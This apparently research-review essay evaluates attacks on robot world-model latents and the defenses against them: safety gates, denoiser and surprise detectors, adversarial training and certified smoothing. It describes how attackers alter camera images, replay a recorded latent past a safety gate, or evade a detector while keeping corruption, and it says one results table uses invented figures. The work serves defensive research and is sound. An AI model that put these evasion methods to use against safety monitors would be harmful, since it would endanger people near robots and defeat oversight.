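Nobody appears to have published a test of a latent safety filter against either an image attacker or an oracle attacker. The closest work is *GUARDIAN* (2026), a reachability-based safety filter for systems whose perception models are under adversarial attack. It accounts for uncertainty in the measured state, which is a different problem from errors in a world model's predicted latents.

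### A worked choice for a robot arm

In one example, a robot arm clears glasses from a table. Its policy takes the camera image o and proposes an action, a = π(o). A world model predicts the result of that action, z = W(E(o), a), and a gate that receives only z decides whether the arm may move. An accident happens only if the policy proposes a dangerous action and the gate allows it.

The developer should first confirm that z depends on the proposed action. If the world model receives only the instruction, the gate cannot certify any particular movement, so there is no reason to test it against attacks on z.

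The choice of attacker then changes the result a great deal, as some invented figures show. Each row assumes 1,000 proposed actions.

| Attack | Dangerous proposals | Share the gate admits | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Oracle attacker forces the gate to approve | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Altered image misleads only the policy | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Altered image misleads both | 300 | 50% | 150 |

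The oracle attacker has complete control of the gate but causes few accidents, because the policy receives a clean image and rarely proposes dangerous actions. The image attacker has less control of the gate but causes far more accidents. For this arm, an attack on z is therefore a worst case for the gate but not for the whole system.

If outsiders can alter only the camera image, the main test should give the same altered image to both the policy and the gate. Testing them separately and multiplying the two failure rates could mislead, since the image that best fools the policy may not fool the gate. The developer should also replay a fixed set of known dangerous actions while attacking only the gate's image. This measures how often the gate misses them, without waiting for the policy to err. If the gate lets through none of 150 such actions, its true miss rate under that attack could still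 be as high as about 2%.

An oracle test is a useful screen because a gate that passes it with a large enough ρ also withstands every permitted image. If the gate fails, the developer still has to look for an image that produces the same failure.

The answer is different if the gate runs on a protected computer and an intruder controls the main computer that sends it z. The intruder could replay a z recorded during a harmless movement. This attack needs no optimization and is not limited by the budget ρ, so the developer knows the result of the oracle test before running it. To prevent this, the gate would have to compute z itself, from its own camera feed and the action actually sent to the motors. The attacker to test would then again be one who can alter the image.

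## Which defenses work against which attacker?

A defense can stop only the changes that pass through it. A robust encoder, which barely reacts to small pixel changes, can protect a robot from an altered camera image, but not from an attacker who changes the predicted latents, z, after the encoder and predictor have finished. Protecting the memory that holds z can stop that attacker, but not one who alters the image, because an altered image leads to a false z without any tampering in memory.

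| Defense | Attacker alters the image | Attacker writes to z after prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Robust encoder or image filter | Can help | No effect |
| Message authentication | Helps only if the change happens in transit | Stops outsiders on the link, but not a dishonest sender |
| Memory protection | No effect | Can block writes to a stored z |
| Detector that reads z | Can help if the false z looks unusual | Can help if nobody can write to z after the check |
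| Comparison of z with the next camera frame | Weak if the altered frames agree with one another | Can expose a false prediction, but only after the robot has moved |

Image filters act before the encoder and so have the same limits.

### Protecting messages and memory

Message authentication lets a program check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. It would stop an outsider from altering the picture that ForeAct's server returns to the robot, or camera frames in transit. It can't help if the image is already false when the camera program sends it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) makes this point about the security layer of ROS 2, which protects messages once they enter the communication system but doesn't verify that they match the robot's physical state.

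Developers also have to turn this protection on through configuration files and environment variables, according to the ROS documentation. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, reports that the setup is so burdensome that teams often use no security at all.

Memory protection has gaps too. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that an attacker can flip bits in an NVIDIA GPU's memory, reducing the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits. With error correction turned off, the attack in *GPUThor* (2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on several GPUs. The paper also reports 387 double flips, which error correction can detect but not repair, and 2 triple flips, which it would have missed. By these counts, error correction would repair or detect nearly all the flips, although the paper calls it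 easily bypassed. Scattered bit flips also give an attacker much less control than writing a chosen future into z.

A detector that reads z protects the consumer only if both receive the same z. If the program writes z back to shared memory after the check, an attacker with write access can replace it before the consumer reads it. Running the detector and the consumer in one protected process, on a private copy of z, would prevent this replacement.

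### The denoiser detector

Chen and colleagues propose a detector that uses LingBot-VA's own prediction network and needs no extra training. This network, the denoiser, turns random noise into a future in several steps. At each step it computes a velocity, v, which is the direction and speed of the next move. The detector applies the denoiser to a finished prediction at three low noise levels and averages the size of the result over the future frames:

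s(z) = average of ‖v(z, t)‖ for t = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.97

The denoiser has learned what natural futures look like, so an unnatural prediction should produce a larger velocity. The detector flags a prediction if s(z) exceeds a threshold. Unlike the fidelity verifier in the same paper, it doesn't need the clean prediction for comparison, so a robot could use it while running. Chen and colleagues call the detector parameter-free, although someone still has to choose the threshold.

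They tested it on eight tasks with altered images:

| Budget ε | AUC | Attacked predictions flagged, at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 100% |

Simple statistics, such as the largest value in z, did no better than chance, so the denoiser adds information. But the sample is very small. The figures fit a comparison of eight clean predictions with eight attacked ones. If so, a false-positive rate of 5% or less means that none of the eight clean predictions raised a false alarm, and the true rate could still be as high as about 31%.

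Chen and colleagues' larger safety-gate test gave an AUC of only 0.771. If the scores for clean and attacked predictions follow bell curves of equal width, the gate would flag about 28% of attacked predictions at a 5% false-positive rate. The larger test may have used a weaker attack, but the abstract's "AUC 1.0" still looks optimistic.

The detector was also weakest at the smallest budget, 0.1, which is at least 12 brightness steps. The later attack by Dai and colleagues made LingBot-VA fail with 4 brightness steps, and nobody has published a test of the detector at that level.

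### Does the detector withstand an informed attacker?

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the detector and try to avoid it. They report four versions of this attack, each putting more weight on avoiding detection than the last. Corruption is again 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the attacked and clean predictions, and the angles are calculated from the corruption values.

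| Corruption | Angle from the clean prediction | Detector score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.279 | 44° | 0.562 | 1.00 |
| 0.241 | 41° | 0.407 | 0.88 |
| 0.156 | 32° | 0.345 | 0.31 |
| 0.064 | 21° | 0.337 | 0.06 |

Clean predictions score 0.369 on average. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually rates attacked predictions as more natural than clean ones.

In Chen and colleagues' results, an attacker can reduce the detector's AUC to 0.31, at which point it has failed, and still keep 56% of the original corruption. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the defense holds because an attacker can evade it only by giving up corruption. The remaining corruption, 0.156, is larger than the 0.135 behind the paper's headline claim that the attack is 60 times as strong as noise, and it would be enough to make their fidelity verifier reject the prediction at a threshold of 0.9. The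 attacker loses most of the effect only in the last row, where the AUC is 0.06.

Flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones would catch some of these predictions. But the AUC passes through 0.5 somewhere between the second and third rows, where clean and attacked scores probably overlap too much for either rule to work well.

Corruption measures only the distance from one particular prediction, so a corrupted prediction can still be a natural future. For example, the clean prediction for a different instruction, which served as a target in the steering experiment, has a corruption of 0.11. This contradicts the paper's explanation of the supposed trade-off, which is that a corrupted prediction must leave the manifold of natural futures.

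The test covers four tasks, and the AUC values are consistent with just 16 pairs of clean and attacked predictions. All the attacks changed the image, so the test doesn't show whether the defense works against an attacker who writes directly to z. The defense relies on the difficulty of finding an image that produces a natural-looking false future, and an oracle attacker doesn't need such an image. A denoiser that also receives recent camera frames might react to a future that doesn't fit the scene, but that would need a separate test.

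### Surprise monitors

A world model's past predictions can also serve as a check on new images. LeWorldModel's surprise score is the squared distance between the latent state it predicted and the encoding of the frame that arrived:

surprise = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − E(o_{t+1})‖²

Maes and colleagues tested this score on scenes in which an object suddenly changed color or jumped to a random place. The score consistently rose when objects jumped. It was not designed to detect attacks, but Bhosikar and colleagues tested whether it could. They used 498 short clips from Push-T in which the attack moved the block's encoded position by about 17 pixels.

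| What the attacker alters | Rise in surprise | Clips flagged at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 23 to 132 times | 100% |
| Every frame, consistently | 2.8 to 5.6 times | 42% to 59% |
| The goal image | Not measured | None |

A single altered frame looks like an object that jumps away and back, which the score was built to detect. When all the frames are consistent with the false position, the block seems to move normally and the predictions fit. The monitor still catches about half of these clips, but that is too few for an operator to rely on. It also raises an alarm on one clean clip in 20, which may be too many for a robot that works all day.

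The monitor never checks the goal image, because the model never predicts it. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal's latent state with that of the first camera frame. This may not help much on Push-T, where the task is to move the block, so a goal image that shows it in a false position looks like any other goal. If the goal image is a stored file, a digital signature made when the operator chose it would reveal any later change. Authenticating camera images, however, can't establish that they show the real scene.

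When used as a detector, the Gaussian regularizer from LeWorldModel's training could not separate attacks from ordinary variation. It flagged 49% to 100% of clean batches in which little moved.

Against an oracle attacker, unlike an image attacker, a surprise monitor can compare the prediction with a genuine next camera frame. If the attacker changes z to show a safe movement and the movement goes badly, the frame will contradict the prediction. The monitor must use the same z that the consumer read. The warning comes after the movement, which is too late for a safety gate, and a planner never gets one for the candidates it rejects, since the robot doesn't carry them out.

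### Ignoring surprising input

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use surprise to decide which input a Dreamer agent should use. With several sensors, their method looks for the subset whose data agree best with the model's prediction:

choose the sensors that minimize D_KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the model's estimate of the latent state after it receives the data and p is its prediction beforehand. During training, they randomly remove sensors so that the agent learns to manage without some of them.

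With one camera, the method reconstructs each image and flags it as suspicious if the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal. It then tries to clean up the image. If that fails, the agent ignores the image and continues from its predicted latent state until an acceptable image arrives.

In driving simulations with glare, blocked views, jitter and other faults, agents using these methods generally kept more of their performance than the alternatives. The one-camera version also worked with Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a video world model. With 75% of the input frames distorted, it raised a combined score for video quality from 0.755 to 0.810.

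These tests cover natural faults. In every multi-sensor experiment, at least one sensor was unaffected, and none of the faults was designed to agree with the model's prediction. An attacker's false data might agree with it. If a pedestrian steps into the road and an attacker makes one camera show an empty street, the false image may be closer to the model's prediction than the true one, so the rule could keep the attacked camera and discard the accurate one.

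While the fallback makes the agent ignore its camera, the agent relies entirely on z, and new images no longer correct its predictions. This is a reasonable response to a dirty lens if the agent uses the time to stop safely. But it gives an oracle attacker more influence, and an image attacker could trigger the fallback by making the camera unusable.

### Adversarial training of the predictor

Adversarial training exposes a model to worst-case perturbations while it learns. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, applied it to the predictor of DINO-WM. They left the image encoder unchanged and trained the predictor to minimize

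max ‖W(E(o) + δ_z, a + δ_a) − E(o′)‖²

over small changes to the latent state, δ_z, and the action, δ_a. Here o′ is the actual next frame. The predictor therefore learns to give the right answer from a slightly wrong latent state. A single gradient step finds each perturbation, which keeps the cost low enough for large datasets.

Parthasarathy and colleagues used adversarial training to improve planning. A planner that searches with gradients can get stuck when small changes in the action cause erratic changes in the prediction, and adversarial training smooths out those erratic changes. With the Adam optimizer and regular replanning, the success rate rose from 76% to 92% on Push-T, from 68% to 94% in PointMaze and from 80% to 94% on Wall. They mention robustness to adversaries only as a possible further benefit and didn't test it.

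Adversarial training of the predictor probably has limited benefit. It leaves the encoder unchanged, so an altered image moves the encoding as far as it did before. The predictor can compensate only if that movement is small enough to resemble those in training. It shouldn't compensate for a movement that matches a real change in the scene, because it would then ignore real changes as well. The training doesn't protect against a false goal image, which never goes through the predictor. It also can't prevent an oracle attacker from changing z, because that change happens after the predictor has finished. The perturbation in the formula is in latent space, but it applies to the encoding of the present scene and not to the predicted latents.

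Training the encoder adversarially would address image attacks more directly. Bhosikar and colleagues list this as a candidate defense for LeWorldModel, along with smoothing the image or reducing its number of color levels. They tested none of these and warn that attackers routinely break detectors they know about.

### Flow-JEPA and robustness to noise

Huo, Song and Luo (2026), in *Flow-JEPA*, change how LeWorldModel predicts. Flow-JEPA generates the whole future together instead of one step at a time, which is meant to stop early errors from accumulating. It starts from random latents and learns a velocity that moves them toward the true future, given the current latent state and the actions. Training uses points along the way:

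Z_τ = (1 − τ) Z_0 + τ Z

where Z_0 is random, Z is the true sequence of future latents, and τ runs from 0 to 1. The predictor therefore gets practice at moving disturbed latents back toward natural ones.

Huo and colleagues tested both models with a patch of random noise in the background, away from the robot and the objects. They ran 50 episodes per setting.

| Environment | LeWorldModel, with noise | Flow-JEPA, with noise |
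|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 76% | 96% |
| Reacher | 74% | 90% |
| Push-T | 58% | 90% |
| Cube | 58% | 66% |
| Average | 67% | 86% |

Without noise, average success was 86% for LeWorldModel and 92% for Flow-JEPA. Flow-JEPA still did better under noise when Huo and colleagues varied the noise strength on Reacher, although at one patch size its lead was only two points. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of predicting the whole future at once from the effect of training with random latents.

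None of these tests involved an attacker, and on LeWorldModel a small attack did more harm than much larger noise. On Push-T, the noise patch had a standard deviation of 100 brightness steps at its center and lowered success from 96% to 58%. The attack by Bhosikar and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 4 steps and lowered success from 87% to 32%. The two tests used different episodes and affected different areas.

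Flow-JEPA might resist some image attacks, especially those that produce encodings unlike those of natural scenes. It has no obvious way to resist an attack that makes the encoder encode the image as a natural scene with the block in the wrong place. A better predictor would not help, because it would predict the future of that wrong scene more accurately.

### Preparing for the worst plausible prediction

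A consumer can also allow for errors in z. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, train a latent safety filter against a second network that chooses the worst plausible next state:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a min_d V(z′_d) }

As in the original latent safety filter, ℓ(z) is negative when a latent state shows a failure. The minimum over d is new and covers the alternative predictions the second network may choose. Each alternative must stay close to the model's own predicted distribution and resemble latents from the training data.

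On a real robot arm, the filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The same approach raised success from 35% to 70% when the robot used it to choose among several proposed actions.

This filter considers only plausible states, whereas the one by Cao and Bansal searches everything within a certain latent distance. Seo and Bajcsy argue that latent distance can mislead, because a nearby latent may represent something physically impossible, and a filter that guards against impossible events will block too many safe actions. Their argument is good when the uncertainty is natural, such as an unknown amount of oil on a spatula. But an oracle attacker can write an impossible latent as easily as a possible one, so Cao and Bansal's cruder search is better suited to that attacker.

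An image attack can also mislead this filter earlier, because all the possible futures it evaluates start from the encoding of the current image. If an altered image moves a glass in that encoding, the filter computes the worst case for the wrong scene. Seo and Bajcsy set the range of possible outcomes statistically, so that it includes the true outcome with a chosen probability. This guarantee assumes that new episodes resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker can make them differ.

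### What a certified latent radius would guarantee

Certification proves that no change below a certain size can alter a decision. Tests can't do this, because they cover only the perturbations someone tried, as *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) notes. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, show how to certify a decision based on latents. They add random Gaussian noise to the latent many times, let the classifier decide each time, and take the most common answer. The certified radius is

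R_z = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose a safety gate uses σ = 1 and answers "safe" 90% of the time and "unsafe" 10% of the time. The radius is then 1.28. No change to the latent with a Euclidean length below 1.28 can reverse the gate's majority decision.

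The certificate would guarantee protection against an oracle attacker whose budget ρ is below 1.28, but a real intruder has no reason to stay within that limit. It also guarantees only that the attacker can't change the decision, so it can certify a wrong decision if the world model has mistakenly predicted a safe movement. If the robot's policy reads the camera image directly, the certificate doesn't cover that input.

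Against an image attacker, the certified radius is the latent radius divided by the Lipschitz constant L of everything between the image and the latent. Zeng and colleagues build encoders with L = 1, so the radius stays the same. Ordinary world models don't have this property. In LeWorldModel, changing each pixel by one brightness step can move the encoding by 6.4 units, so a latent radius of 1.28 guarantees robustness to changes of at most a fifth of a step per pixel. Pixel values in an ordinary image change by whole steps, so the certificate covers no altered image.

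More noise would increase the radius, but only if the gate's outputs stayed equally consistent. For the radius to cover one brightness step, σ would have to be at least 5. In LeWorldModel's 192 dimensions, noise of that size has a typical length of about 69, while unrelated scenes are about 20 apart, so the gate's outputs would probably be close to random.

Certificates are also slow to evaluate, usually requiring more than 100,000 noisy samples per image. Zeng and colleagues reduced the average time for a small image from about 12 seconds to 8 by adding the noise to the latent instead of the image, but that is still far too slow for a robot that has to approve several movements a second. A robot also makes many decisions in each episode. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), which studies certificates for reinforcement learning, derives a separate limit for each step, and its guarantee for the rest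 of an episode holds only if the attacker stays within the limit at every remaining step.
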